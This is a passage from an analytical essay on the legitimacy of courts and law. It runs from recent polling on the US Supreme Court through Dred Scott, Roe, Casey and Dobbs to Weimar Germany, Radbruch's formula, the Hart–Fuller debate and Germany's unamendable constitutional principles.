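The political scientist Jeffery Mondak compared a court's legitimacy to capital. As *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (2023) summarises his hypothesis, the Supreme Court can make people more willing to accept an unpopular ruling, but loses some of its legitimacy each time it does so. For many years the Court seemed to have plenty of legitimacy. According to WashU, where Gibson works, he found that even *Bush v. Gore*, which in effect decided the 2000 presidential election, had not undermined public support for the Court.

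Gibson surveyed Americans again in July 2022, weeks after the Court overturned the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and concluded that this time the Court's legitimacy was at risk. In *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky and his colleagues used a longer record, including eight waves of interviews with a panel and 18 national surveys spread over two decades. They report little sign of a partisan split in earlier years and a clear one in 2022 and 2023. By then, Democrats and Republicans were divided over whether they liked and trusted the Court, and also over whether it was legitimate and should be reformed.

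The parties had disagreed about the Court before, at least about whether they liked it. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) gives figures going back to the 1980s. These are some of the percentages with a favourable view, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters:

| | July 2015 | Aug 2019 | April 2021 | Jan 2022 | Aug 2022 | July 2026 |
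|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 33 | 85 | 67 | 65 | 73 | 69 |
| Democrats | 61 | 57 | 65 | 46 | 28 | 25 |

In July 2015, just after the same-sex marriage ruling, the partisan gap in opinion of the Court was 28 points. Republicans' opinion had recovered by 2019, but by then President Trump had appointed two justices. Republicans may have forgiven the Court because they expected it to start ruling their way. Democrats have had no reason to expect that since 2022, and after four years their opinion hasn't recovered at all.

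The abortion ruling was not responsible for all of the decline in Democrats' opinion of the Court. The share with a favourable view fell by 37 points between April 2021 and August 2022, and 19 points of that drop had occurred by January 2022, five months before the Court announced its decision.

The newest polls show Republicans becoming unhappy with the Court too. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) put approval in July 2026 at 33% overall and 12% among Democrats. Republican approval had dropped from 79% to 58% in less than a year, during which the Court had rejected Trump's legal basis for tariffs and his limits on birthright citizenship. Gallup's overall figure was 34% in September, according to *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Marquette Law School's figure was higher that month, at 43%, but Republican approval in its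 poll had fallen by 10 points in a year, according to *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026). Pollsters use different methods, so it's safer to compare each one's figures with its own earlier results.

Few people have deep moral convictions about tariffs, so approval evidently also falls when people lose on ordinary political questions. That makes it hard to say how much of the Democrats' anger is specifically moral.

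### Disapproval and obedience

People can disapprove of the US Supreme Court and still think its rulings are binding. In September 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) found that 84% of Americans thought a president must obey the Court, while approval of the Court was evenly split. So at least a third of the public must have disapproved of the Court and still said a president had to obey it.

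In Marquette's poll early in 2025, 62% of Americans opposed the decision to overturn the right to abortion, and 83% said that presidents must follow the Court's rulings (CNN, 2025). Even if the other 17% all opposed the abortion decision, at least 45% of the public opposed it and still thought the Court's rulings bound a president. This is good evidence that people can still willingly accept the Court's authority after a serious defeat.

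But the question is about what a president should do, and it's easier to demand that a politician obey a ruling than to obey one yourself. Many Democrats in 2025 also wanted the courts to restrain the president. A better test is whether the president's own supporters think he should obey, and a smaller majority of them do. In a March 2026 survey in North Carolina, reported in Carolina Journal's *Most NC residents say defying Supreme Court would affect midterm vote*, 70% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said a president should not go on enforcing a policy after the Court had ruled it unconstitutional.

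None of these polls asked people whether they would obey a ruling that they thought permitted murder. The polls also come from the United States, whose citizens have two centuries of experience with a powerful court. *Losing but Accepting*, which Gibson wrote with Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson, notes that research on whether rulings change public opinion comes mainly from that country. It cites as an exception a 2007 study by Vanessa Baird and Debra Javeline on Russia, where people have had much less reason to trust judges.

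It is even harder to learn from surveys what would happen if people stopped believing that law had any authority. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose that belief, and those who distrust one court usually still believe in the constitution that created it. The closest group in these polls is the 16% who told Marquette in 2025 that a president may ignore the Supreme Court, but many of them may have thought the law gave him that power.

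## Have courts ended moral conflicts by deciding them?

Judges have sometimes tried to end a moral dispute permanently. The losing side's later actions are better evidence of whether this works than what people say in interviews.

### Slavery in the territories

Dred Scott, a slave from Missouri, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in Illinois and in a northern territory, where slavery was illegal. By the time his case reached the US Supreme Court, Americans were bitterly divided over whether slavery could spread into the western territories. In his inaugural address on 4 March 1857 (reprinted by Teaching American History), President James Buchanan said this was a question for the judges, who would settle it "speedily and finally". He promised to submit cheerfully to their decision, "whatever this may be". According to the American Presidency Project's *James Buchanan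 (15) Events Timeline*, he already knew the substance of the decision and had worked to shape it.

Two days later the Court ruled against Scott by seven votes to two. According to Oxford University Press' *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the majority held that Scott could not sue in a federal court because he was not a citizen. It also held that the Missouri Compromise, an 1820 law that kept slavery out of much of the West, was unconstitutional, and that slaves were property whose owners' right to keep them was protected by the Fifth Amendment. The Court could have said much less, since Justice Samuel Nelson rejected Scott's claim on a single point of Missouri law. Justice Wayne wrote that the others went further because opinion was so divided that "the peace and harmony of the country required" a judicial settlement.

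The Republican Party, then three years old, existed mainly to keep slavery out of the territories. The Court had just declared that policy unconstitutional, so Republicans could accept the ruling only by giving up their party's main purpose. In 1858 the Democratic senator Stephen Douglas defended the ruling as a decision from which there was "no appeal this side of Heaven", as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Court History* recounts. His challenger, Abraham Lincoln, answered that a single decision settles only the case before the Court, not the future of the country.

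After Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, Southern states began to secede. They had won in court but would not accept losing an election. According to Touro University, Buchanan was still telling the North that the dispute could end peacefully if it accepted the Dred Scott decision. More than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. In 1862, with most Southern members gone from Congress, the side that had lost in court had enough power to defy the ruling and ban slavery in the territories.

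The decision made a compromise harder to reach, because Congress could no longer lawfully offer one like the Missouri Compromise of 1820. But it did not cause the war by itself, since settlers in Kansas were already killing one another over slavery.

### An appeal to end the division

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. Many people expected the justices to overrule it in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Instead three of them, all appointed by Republican presidents, wrote a joint opinion that kept the right until a fetus could survive outside the womb. Before that point, states could regulate abortion but not place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking one. The Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period but struck down a requirement that a wife notify her husband. The three justices said that some of them found abortion deeply offensive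 to their own morals, but that this could not control their decision.

They also explained what they thought such a ruling was for, in a passage that National Review quotes with disapproval. They wrote that the Court sometimes calls "the contending sides of a national controversy to end their national division" and accept a common mandate rooted in the Constitution. People who accept a ruling they dislike may suffer for it, so the Court promises in return to stand by the ruling. This gives the justices as well as the public a content-independent reason to respect it, so even a justice who doubted *Roe* had some reason to uphold it.

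But the appeal had the same weakness as the Obedience Act. It relied on the Court's claim that the Constitution contained such a mandate, which many opponents of abortion denied.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and compared the joint opinion with *Dred Scott*. He described a portrait, made two years after that case, in which Chief Justice Roger Taney, who wrote its main opinion, looks sad and disillusioned. Scalia thought it no more realistic in 1992 than in 1857 to expect the Court to settle such an issue "speedily and finally". He argued that by taking abortion out of politics, the justices denied the losers "the satisfaction of a fair hearing and an honest fight", and so prolonged the anguish. When the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban on one method of abortion in 2000, he said he was in an "I-told-you-so mood" and recalled the "happy truce" that *Casey* was supposed to bring.

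Raskin (1992), in *Roe v. Wade and the Dred Scott Decision*, called the analogy peculiar. Either side can claim it as a moral comparison. Opponents of abortion see the fetus in Scott's position, as a human being whom judges have denied the law's protection. Supporters see the pregnant woman in his position, because someone else claims control over her body. Scalia's prediction that the ruling would not end the conflict holds up better, though the losers behaved very differently this time. A few extremists murdered doctors, but most of the anti-abortion movement obeyed the law while it lobbied for restrictions and helped elect presidents who would appoint different justices. It also had decades to do this, unlike the Republicans of 1857.

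### Moral assent to the regime

Some of *Casey*'s critics began to doubt the system of government as well as the ruling. In November 1996 First Things, a conservative religious monthly edited by the Catholic priest Richard John Neuhaus, published a symposium on judicial power. In their introduction, *The End of Democracy?*, the editors asked whether "conscientious citizens can no longer give moral assent to the existing regime". In May they had warned that a federal court decision in favour of doctor-assisted suicide could destroy popular support for the system of government.

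The editors complained that judges had taken over questions that citizens ought to decide through elections and debate. They also objected that the law had declared its independence from morality, and held that laws that violate the moral law bind nobody in conscience. They argued that the justices in *Casey* had themselves raised the question of whether their law was legitimate, and had answered it by telling citizens to defer. The symposium's contributors refused to defer. The opinion was meant to end a dispute about abortion, but it helped to start another about the Court's right to decide.

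If voters legalised abortion, the first complaint would disappear but the second would remain. James Dobson, an evangelical leader who supported the symposium, acknowledged that letting Congress overturn the Court's decisions would be "no guarantee of moral policies", though he thought the change might be worth fighting for.

Several allies were appalled. The National Catholic Register's *Indictment of Courts Has Conservatives Divided* reported that the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, the political scientist Walter Berns and the sociologist Peter Berger had resigned from the journal's board. Himmelfarb feared that talk of civil disobedience would discredit every attempt to bring religion into public debate. Christianity Today (1996) agreed that judges were usurping the people's powers but called talk of revolution alarmist.

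The best objections came from people who shared the editors' opinion of the Court. *The End of Democracy?*, a set of responses that the journal printed two months later, pointed to remedies that citizens had not used. William Bennett, a former education secretary, noted that Congress could curb the courts if enough voters wanted it to. If they didn't, he said, the problem lay with citizens as well as judges. The writer Midge Decter saw little or no evidence that millions of Americans felt as alienated as the editors claimed. The law professor Mary Ann Glendon thought the courts could never have taken so much power if other parts of American politics had been healthy.

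First Things' *To Reclaim Our Democratic Heritage* replied that the editors had never called the American government illegitimate. By "regime" they had meant only the judges' usurpation of politics, not the order the Constitution created. They quoted Lincoln's warning that if the Court could fix policy on vital questions, the people would have "practically resigned their government into the hands of that eminent tribunal". The distinction between regime and constitutional order is reasonable, but a citizen who hears that she may no longer owe the regime moral assent could easily miss it.

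The Supreme Court removed one of the editors' grievances in 1997, when it unanimously refused to recognise a constitutional right to assisted suicide. Most religious conservatives kept working through elections, as Bennett had recommended. Their doubts about the Court's authority did not lead to widespread disobedience, perhaps because they still expected to win.

### The question returns to the states

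Opponents of *Roe v. Wade* won in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), when five justices overruled *Roe* and *Casey*. The justices said those decisions had inflamed the national debate and deepened division. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Court cannot permanently resolve a bitter controversy "simply by dictating a settlement and telling the people to move on". The Court returned the question to the people and their elected representatives.

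The dissenters, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, answered that *Roe* and *Casey* had balanced competing values by protecting women's choice early in pregnancy and letting states forbid most abortions later. They also denied that leaving a right to the states is neutral. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Court had withdrawn from the dispute, because its ruling took the right to an abortion away from women in Mississippi. Democrats' opinion of the Court fell accordingly.

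So far, voting on abortion has not settled the conflict much faster than court rulings did. At the start of 2026, 13 states banned abortion at almost every stage of pregnancy, while most others allowed it at least until a fetus could survive outside the womb or close to that point. Voters have not always agreed with their legislators. Missourians put a right to abortion in their state constitution in November 2024, and within seven months legislators had voted to put a repeal on the ballot.

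The states also disagree about whose law applies. The number of abortions nationwide rose after the ruling, partly because doctors in some states mail pills to patients in others. A Texas court ordered one such doctor, Margaret Carpenter of New York, to pay more than $100,000, and a New York county clerk refused to file the judgment. Louisiana charged her with a crime, and New York's governor refused to hand her over. Levinson and Graber (2022) observe in *Justice Accused at 45* that activists on both sides now face the same dilemma of whether to respect official decisions that permit what they regard as a grave wrong.

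### The judges who sent fugitives back

That article's title refers to *Justice Accused* (1975), by the Yale law professor Robert Cover. He studied American judges before the Civil War who hated slavery but still enforced the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped to free states. The 1850 Act paid the official who heard a case $10 if he sent the person back and $5 if he did not.

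Cover focused on four judges, whom the Virginia Quarterly Review lists as Joseph Story, John McLean, Lemuel Shaw and Joseph Swan. He found that when law and conscience conflicted, judges "almost uniformly applied the legal rules". He thought they eased the strain by exaggerating what was at stake in following the law, claiming that the law left them no choice, and placing the responsibility on somebody else.

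Story described the slave trade's horrors at length in an 1822 judgment. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), he upheld slave owners' right to recapture fugitives, writing that the Union could not have been formed without the constitutional clause on fugitives. McLean said in 1853 that judges must look only to the law, and that weighing natural right was for the people and their representatives. In 1859 Swan cast the deciding vote in Ohio's supreme court against releasing men who had rescued a fugitive, although he said he might have helped a fugitive himself. The Republicans declined to renominate him.

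The Virginia Quarterly Review's critic thought Cover had put too much of society's guilt on judges, because the legislature deserves the blame for a clear and wicked statute. He also pointed out that judges often favoured freedom when the rules gave them a choice. In 1834 a court in Washington freed a woman because the list of slaves brought in with her gave her name as "Jo" and did not state her sex.

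Story had reason to fear for the Union, as the outbreak of the Civil War in 1861 showed. But he was protecting peace among white citizens, and the people whom judges sent south into slavery had no say in the bargain. Levinson and Graber suggest that he regarded slaveholders as decent people who were mistaken, and he revered Chief Justice John Marshall, who bought and sold slaves. Enforcing the fugitive slave laws did not calm the North either. In 1854, huge crowds lined the streets of Boston in protest as soldiers marched a fugitive named Anthony Burns to a ship.

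### Killing law

Cover went further in "Nomos and Narrative" (1983). He used the Greek word *nomos* for the whole world of rules and stories within which a community understands right and wrong. The Amish have a nomos, and so did the abolitionists, who believed the Constitution already outlawed slavery. Cover argued that a divided society has too much law, because each community is sure that its own law is binding. A court has to choose among them, so judges "do not create law, but kill it". They declare one community's version to be the law and use the state's force to suppress the rest.

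Cover accepted that courts may sometimes override a community's law. His main example was Bob Jones University, a Christian college that forbade interracial dating and lost its tax exemption. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty in 1983, largely by deferring to the tax authorities' view of public policy. Cover thought both sides deserved a ruling that the Constitution itself forbids public subsidies for racism, because judges who suppress a community's law owe that community a commitment as serious as the one they are overriding. By this standard, the Court in *Casey* was right to invoke a constitutional mandate but should have relied less on people's duty to end their quarrel.

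Cover's word "kill" is too strong for what usually happens to a view of the law that a court rejects. *Roe* stopped states from enforcing the anti-abortion movement's view, but churches and families passed that view on for 49 years, and it is now the law of several states. Cover's account helps explain why a ruling can leave people feeling that judges have rejected their whole way of life, but not why some communities eventually stop fighting.

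*Robert Cover's 'Nomos and Narrative'* (2011) suggests that courts may be the wrong place to choose between competing value systems, and that avoiding violence may depend on finding a way to live together despite disagreement, based on shared sentiment.

### Ireland's two referendums

Irish voters have decided questions about abortion directly, by referendum. In 1983, 67% of them approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. Campaigners had wanted to keep judges and politicians from deciding the question. But in 1992 Ireland's Supreme Court held that the amendment allowed a suicidal 14-year-old, pregnant after a rape, to have an abortion. Voters refused to remove the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion later that year and again in 2002.

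In 2016 the government convened a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, chosen at random to reflect the population and chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced a decision about abortion, and discussed the evidence in small groups. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment unchanged in the constitution, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, mostly with a time limit. A parliamentary committee reviewed their work and recommended a limit of 12 weeks. The government outlined its proposed law before the referendum, so voters knew roughly what would follow.

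In Ireland's referendum on 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted to repeal the Eighth Amendment, which had given the unborn a constitutional right to life. One of the main campaigns against repeal responded that "a wrong does not become right simply because a majority support it". Its members continued to oppose abortion but didn't dispute the count. Since 2019, Irish law has allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, after a three-day wait, and has let doctors refuse to take part.

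The losers had received the fair hearing and honest fight that Scalia wanted for them. It is less clear how much the procedure contributed. The 1983 referendum produced an almost identical majority for the other side, and 35 years of conflict followed. Most voters in a 2018 exit poll said they had always known how they would vote, so the Assembly probably persuaded few of them. It may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now say that ordinary citizens had asked for a change.

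### Do rulings last because opinion has already moved?

Two American scholars would probably say that the Irish settlement has held because Ireland had changed. One of them, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can rarely produce major social change without help from politicians and the public. His main evidence concerns *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against racial segregation in state schools. Ten years later, about 1% of Black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and threatened to withhold money from segregated schools, and by 1972 the figure was about 91%.

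Michael Klarman, a legal historian, added in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004) that the justices were following a change in national opinion that the Second World War had hastened. He argued that *Brown* had its most important effect indirectly, by provoking a backlash that brought hard-line segregationists to power in the South. Their violence against peaceful demonstrators, which people elsewhere watched on television, built support for the Civil Rights Act. In her argument against *First Things*, Decter had said more simply that "what the court actually follows is the culture". The journal's editors accepted that the people had effectively ratified *Brown* by consent.

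*Loving v. Virginia* (1967) is a harder case for this explanation. The Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage, which 16 states still had. The judge who convicted Richard and Mildred Loving had said that God put the races on separate continents because He did not intend them to mix. In 1968, only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. The ruling lasted anyway, and by 2021 approval had reached 94%. Klarman could answer that opinion was already moving, since approval had been 4% in 1958, and that most states had repealed such laws or never had them. The ruling also required little of its opponents, who could still choose not to marry someone of another race.

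But people in 1973 could have said much the same about *Roe*. Several states had recently relaxed their abortion laws, and in a 1972 Gallup poll 64% of Americans thought the decision should be left to a woman and her doctor. That trend then stalled, and the share who wanted abortion illegal in all circumstances was 22% in 1975 and still 19% in 2021. Public opinion explains fairly well, in hindsight, which rulings survived, but in 1973 it would have been a poor guide to *Roe*'s future. Opponents also thought abortion had a victim, so they still objected even though nobody was required to have one.

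If Rosenberg and Klarman are right, whether a settlement lasts has little to do with the normative basis of law. But opinion can take decades to change, and someone has to enforce the ruling in the meantime. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower had doubts about *Brown* and had refused to endorse it publicly, but he sent the 101st Airborne Division to get the students in. "Our personal opinions about the decision have no bearing on the matter of enforcement," he told the country. Story had reasoned in much the same way when he enforced the law on fugitive slaves.

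## What happens when procedures survive but their moral claim does not?

Eisenhower could put aside his own view of *Brown* because he didn't doubt that the legal order behind it deserved enforcing. In Germany in the early 1930s, courts still sat and parties still fought elections, but millions of people thought the republic had no moral claim on them. Many nationalists believed traitors had founded it in 1918, and Communists saw it as a cover for class rule. In the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together won just over half the vote. Most of their supporters had strong moral views and thought the republic violated them.

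As a witness at a trial in Leipzig in 1930, Adolf Hitler swore that his party would seek power only by constitutional means, and added that it would then give the state the form it thought right.

### Schmitt's open door

The constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt argued in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) that a constitution that is neutral about values had no good defence against a party that would use a majority to shut its rivals out of power. In a parliamentary state, law is whatever the majority enacts, and the losers have reason to accept it as long as they have an equal chance of becoming the majority later. A neutral constitution must offer this chance to every party, including one that will abolish it after winning once.

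Schmitt also thought that lawful power carries a "premium". A party in office interprets vague terms such as "public safety and order". Courts and officials presume that its measures are lawful, and people have to obey its orders at once, even if a judge later overturns them. Suppose a government closes the opposition's newspapers two weeks before an election, and a court rules three months later that it had no right to do so. By then the opposition may have lost the election.

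A government could deny an equal chance of winning power to parties that would abolish that chance, but it would then be using the premium of holding office to decide which of its rivals were legal. Schmitt wanted Germans to give up neutrality and defend the values in the second half of their constitution, which protected marriage, religion and property, among other things. In practice he relied on the directly elected president. Kelsen had answered in 1931 that a president takes part in political conflicts and can't be their neutral judge, so a court should guard the constitution. He also thought democrats had to live with the risk from parties hostile to democracy.

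In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used the president's emergency powers to remove the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. Prussia sued. Schmitt appeared for the national government, and Prussia's lawyers used his own theory of the equal chance against him. The court ruled that the ousted ministers still represented Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, but it let Papen's commissioners, who controlled the police, go on running Prussia.

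Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. When the Nazis dismissed Kelsen from his chair at Cologne, Schmitt was the only member of the law faculty who didn't sign a petition supporting him, and in 1934 he publicly defended Hitler's murder of political opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* describes a dispute over whether his Weimar writings defended the liberal order or already had much in common with fascism. His account of the premium can be right either way. His remedy looks worse in hindsight, because Hitler came to power through the presidency, without winning a majority.

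### Was the Enabling Act lawful?

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, when the Nazis held about a third of the seats in the Reichstag, the national parliament. Four weeks later, after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and protection against arbitrary arrest. The police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote in the 5 March election.

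On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. It passed by 444 votes to 94 while storm troopers crowded the building, and only the Social Democrats voted against it. The government had kept out all 81 Communists, and 26 Social Democrats were absent, many of them in prison or in hiding.

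In 1946 a prosecutor in Saxony argued that Nazi legislation had never been valid, because Hitler had obtained the two-thirds majority only by arresting the Communists and threatening other members. Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, quoted this argument but added a correction from his colleague Walter Jellinek, who said the majority had not depended only on removing the Communists. The numbers, with the Centre Party's 73 members treated as a block, are roughly these:

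| | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 359 | 444 |
| All 647 members vote, and the absent ones vote no | 432 | 444 |
| The absent members stay away, and the Centre votes no | 359 | 371 |
| All 647 members vote, and the absent ones and the Centre vote no | 432 | 371 |

The second row shows that Jellinek was right, but the last two show that the arrests still mattered. In a full house, the Centre could have blocked the Act. With so many opponents missing, it could no longer do this alone, so it had less to bargain with.

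The majority in the Reichsrat, which also had to approve the Act, is harder to defend. Commissioners installed by the national government cast votes on Prussia's behalf, although the court had ruled in October that those votes belonged to the ousted ministers. By a strict standard the Act was probably unlawful, but nobody who could enforce that standard tried to. Radbruch's note also raises the possibility that a regime that seizes power can make valid law simply by establishing itself, which would make the defects of March 1933 irrelevant.

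By July 1933 the Nazi government had banned every other party. It still valued legal form, so it renewed the Enabling Act three times and never formally repealed the Weimar constitution.

### Ordinary courts beside unchecked power

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer and Social Democrat, practised in Berlin until 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941), he described what he had seen as two systems running Germany side by side. In the *normative state*, courts and officials applied statutes to contracts, wages, patents and property, much as they had before 1933. In the *prerogative state*, the party and the secret police did what they liked to anyone they considered a political enemy. The police also decided which matters were political, so the courts kept only the cases the police left to them.

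In 1938, a Berlin court tried the Protestant pastor Martin Niemöller for his attacks on the regime's church policy. It sentenced him to time he had already served while awaiting trial. The secret police then took him to a concentration camp, where Hitler kept him as a personal prisoner.

The prerogative state also affected cases that stayed in court. A film company could end its contract with the director Erik Charell if illness, death or a similar cause stopped him from working. In 1936 Germany's highest civil court held that being Jewish was a similar cause. The ruling treated a living man as legally dead, although the judges reached it by interpreting a clause, as judges do in any contract case.

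Fraenkel thought the regime kept the normative state because a modern economy needs people to keep their contracts. A German shopkeeper whom the police had no reason to notice could sue a customer who didn't pay and expect to win. For him, the law still coordinated behaviour much as the theorists of convention would predict. So a legal system can keep working for most people after it has lost any moral claim on them, even when it has stopped protecting others.

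### Radbruch and the informer

After the war, German courts had to decide how to deal with people who had used this system to get others killed. Puttfarken, a justice department clerk, had reported a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and was to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death. In 1946 a court in Thuringia tried Puttfarken, who essentially admitted that he had meant to send Göttig to the gallows.

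No statute had required Puttfarken to report him, but it was hard to say what crime Puttfarken had committed. The prosecutor argued that Puttfarken had committed murder by using the judges as his weapon. If the court rejected this, the prosecutor said, the judges were murderers and Puttfarken was their accomplice. The court chose the second theory and sentenced him to life in prison. This was awkward because it implied that a German judge could commit murder by passing sentence under a German statute.

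Radbruch set out a test for such cases, which lawyers now call his formula. A duly enacted statute normally prevails even if it is unjust, because people need law they can rely on. It must give way to justice in two situations:

- The conflict between the statute and justice reaches an intolerable degree.
- The lawmakers did not even attempt justice, and deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch called its core. Such a statute is not law at all.

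He thought the second test disqualified whole portions of Nazi law, including statutes that treated human beings as subhuman. Equality, in his view, had been missing from the start. In 1932 the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg defended five storm troopers who had murdered a Communist, arguing that murders were not all alike and that patriotic motives deserved different treatment.

Radbruch preferred the prosecutor's first theory, provided Puttfarken had intended Göttig's death. He was less willing to punish judges, who could be guilty of murder only if they had intended to pervert the law. He doubted that judges trained to recognise only enacted law could have intended this. He also warned that the formula endangered legal certainty, so he thought only a higher court or a legislature should declare statutes void.

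The word "intolerable" is little help to a divided country. Some opponents of assisted dying consider any law permitting it intolerable, and Radbruch admitted he couldn't draw the line more sharply. His second test is more precise, but it depends on what lawmakers intended, and most unjust laws come from people who believe they are being fair. The formula therefore works best for regimes that nearly everyone condemns afterwards. In 1968 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used such reasoning to hold that a 1941 decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had been void from the beginning. In the 1990s German courts drew on the formula to convict East German guards who had shot people at the border.

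### Is an evil law still law?

Hart attacked Radbruch's position in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, published the following year. His example was a woman who had reported her husband, a soldier on leave, for insulting Hitler. A military court sentenced him to death but sent him back to the front. In 1949 a Bamberg court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. Hart relied on an inaccurate report and believed the court had convicted her by declaring the Nazi statute void, but it had used other grounds.

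Hart thought Germany had only two honest options. It could leave the woman unpunished, or it could pass a criminal law that openly applied to the past. The second would violate the principle that people should be able to know in advance what is a crime, but at least everyone would see that the principle was being sacrificed. Saying that the old statute had never been law hid that sacrifice. He also thought people would resist wicked governments more readily if they learned to say that something was law but too evil to obey.

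The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that Hart was too quick to treat what the Nazis had produced as law. The Nazis had used secret laws, and a July 1934 statute retroactively legalized Hitler's killings of the previous days. Courts also ignored the wording of statutes. One of the statutes in the informer case covered private remarks only if the speaker should have expected them to become public, yet the court applied it to a man's remarks to his wife. Fuller argued that law has an inner morality, which includes publishing rules, making them clear and applying them as written. In his view, a regime that abandons all this no longer has a legal system to which anyone could owe fidelity.

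Fuller's tests explain why many sentences under the Nazis were lawless, even by the regime's own rules. They give much weaker grounds for criticizing the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which took citizenship from Jews and forbade them to marry other Germans. The government published those laws, wrote them clearly and applied them mostly to the future. Hart later said that there are also principles for poisoning people well, and that nobody would call them a morality.

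In *A Moralistic Case for A-Moralistic Law?*, the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick (1985) gives moral reasons against making a law's validity depend on moral tests. He insists that a rule's validity doesn't settle whether officials are justified in enforcing it or whether citizens are morally obliged to comply. He accepts that laws always need a moral justification, since they interfere with people's lives, and that ideally citizens would obey from a sense of fair obligation to one another. But it doesn't follow that every valid law meets this ideal. He worries that a majority that writes its morality into law takes over questions that belong to individual consciences, and he imagines a constitutional ban on any "establishment of morality".

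He admits that this is paradoxical, because his case against legislating morality is itself a moral one. A supporter of a morally stricter law could say that the two of them now disagree only about which values to enact. Still, his point about validity seems sound. If a statute counts as law only when it is just, a government can claim that its statutes are just because they are law. A citizen who knows that a valid law can be unjust is in a better position to object.

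In this case, the choice of vocabulary may matter less than either side supposed, because Göttig will live whether a judge declares a statute void for injustice or calls it valid but refuses to apply it.

### Did positivism disarm the judges?

Radbruch (1945), in *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy*, told newspaper readers that the slogan "a law is a law" had left lawyers and the public defenceless against statutes that were themselves criminal. If this were true, doubt about law's moral basis would have had terrible consequences. Vinx calls the claim historically unconvincing and points out that it also served to protect judges from prosecution.

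German judges had not been especially obedient to the republic's statutes. In 1924 the association of judges at the highest court warned the government that they might refuse to apply a law on mortgages, because they thought it unfair to lenders whom inflation had ruined. Many judges were also lenient to nationalists. The statistician Emil Gumbel found that 326 of the 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922 went unpunished, compared with 4 of the 22 by the left.

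After 1933, Nazi legal writers attacked positivism as liberal and Jewish. They wanted judges to follow the spirit of the movement when a statute conflicted with it, and a 1935 law let courts punish acts that no statute covered if they deserved punishment according to "healthy popular feeling". Judges who applied statutes strictly would sometimes have obstructed the regime. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, discovered that officials were killing disabled patients from institutions in his care. He protested that no law permitted this and reported a senior official for murder. The minister of justice showed him a letter from Hitler authorising the killings, but Kreyssig would not accept it as law, and the ministry retired him on a pension.

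Kreyssig was a devout Protestant, so his courage probably came more from his faith than from legal theory. But he relied on the rule that killing needs a legal basis, and a positivist could have relied on it too. His case also casts doubt on the defence that judges who resisted would have risked their lives, though one judge's fate is weak evidence of what would have happened to others.

### Principles beyond amendment

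West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, was written to prevent a second Enabling Act. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment, even one passed unanimously, that affects the principles of Article 1 or of Article 20, which covers democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state. Article 21 lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The Basic Law thus gives up the neutrality that Schmitt had criticised, but a court rather than a president decides whether to ban a party, as Kelsen would have preferred.

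This seems to entrench a normative basis rather than supply one. The text says that the German people "acknowledge" inviolable human rights, which suggests that the drafters thought they were recording something they had not created. But somebody still had to choose the wording, and an assembly of state delegates adopted it by 53 votes to 12, under Allied occupation and with no referendum. The fact that 53 delegates put human dignity beyond amendment does not explain why a person should respect it, for the same reason that the Obedience Act would not persuade her.

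Entrenchment also leaves people free to disagree about what dignity requires. In 2020 the Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised help with suicide, reasoning that a person's dignity and autonomy include the freedom to end her life with the help of others. Many opponents of the decision believe that dignity forbids this. In 2023 parliament rejected two bills to regulate the practice.

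Entrenchment can still help by setting a clear limit, so that citizens and officials can recognise an attempt to abolish democracy even when a large majority backs it. In 1933 lawyers generally held that a two-thirds majority could change anything, which made it harder to say what was wrong with the Enabling Act apart from how Hitler had got his votes. But an unamendable clause protects democracy only to the extent that judges, police and soldiers are willing to act on it.

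### The dispute over the AfD

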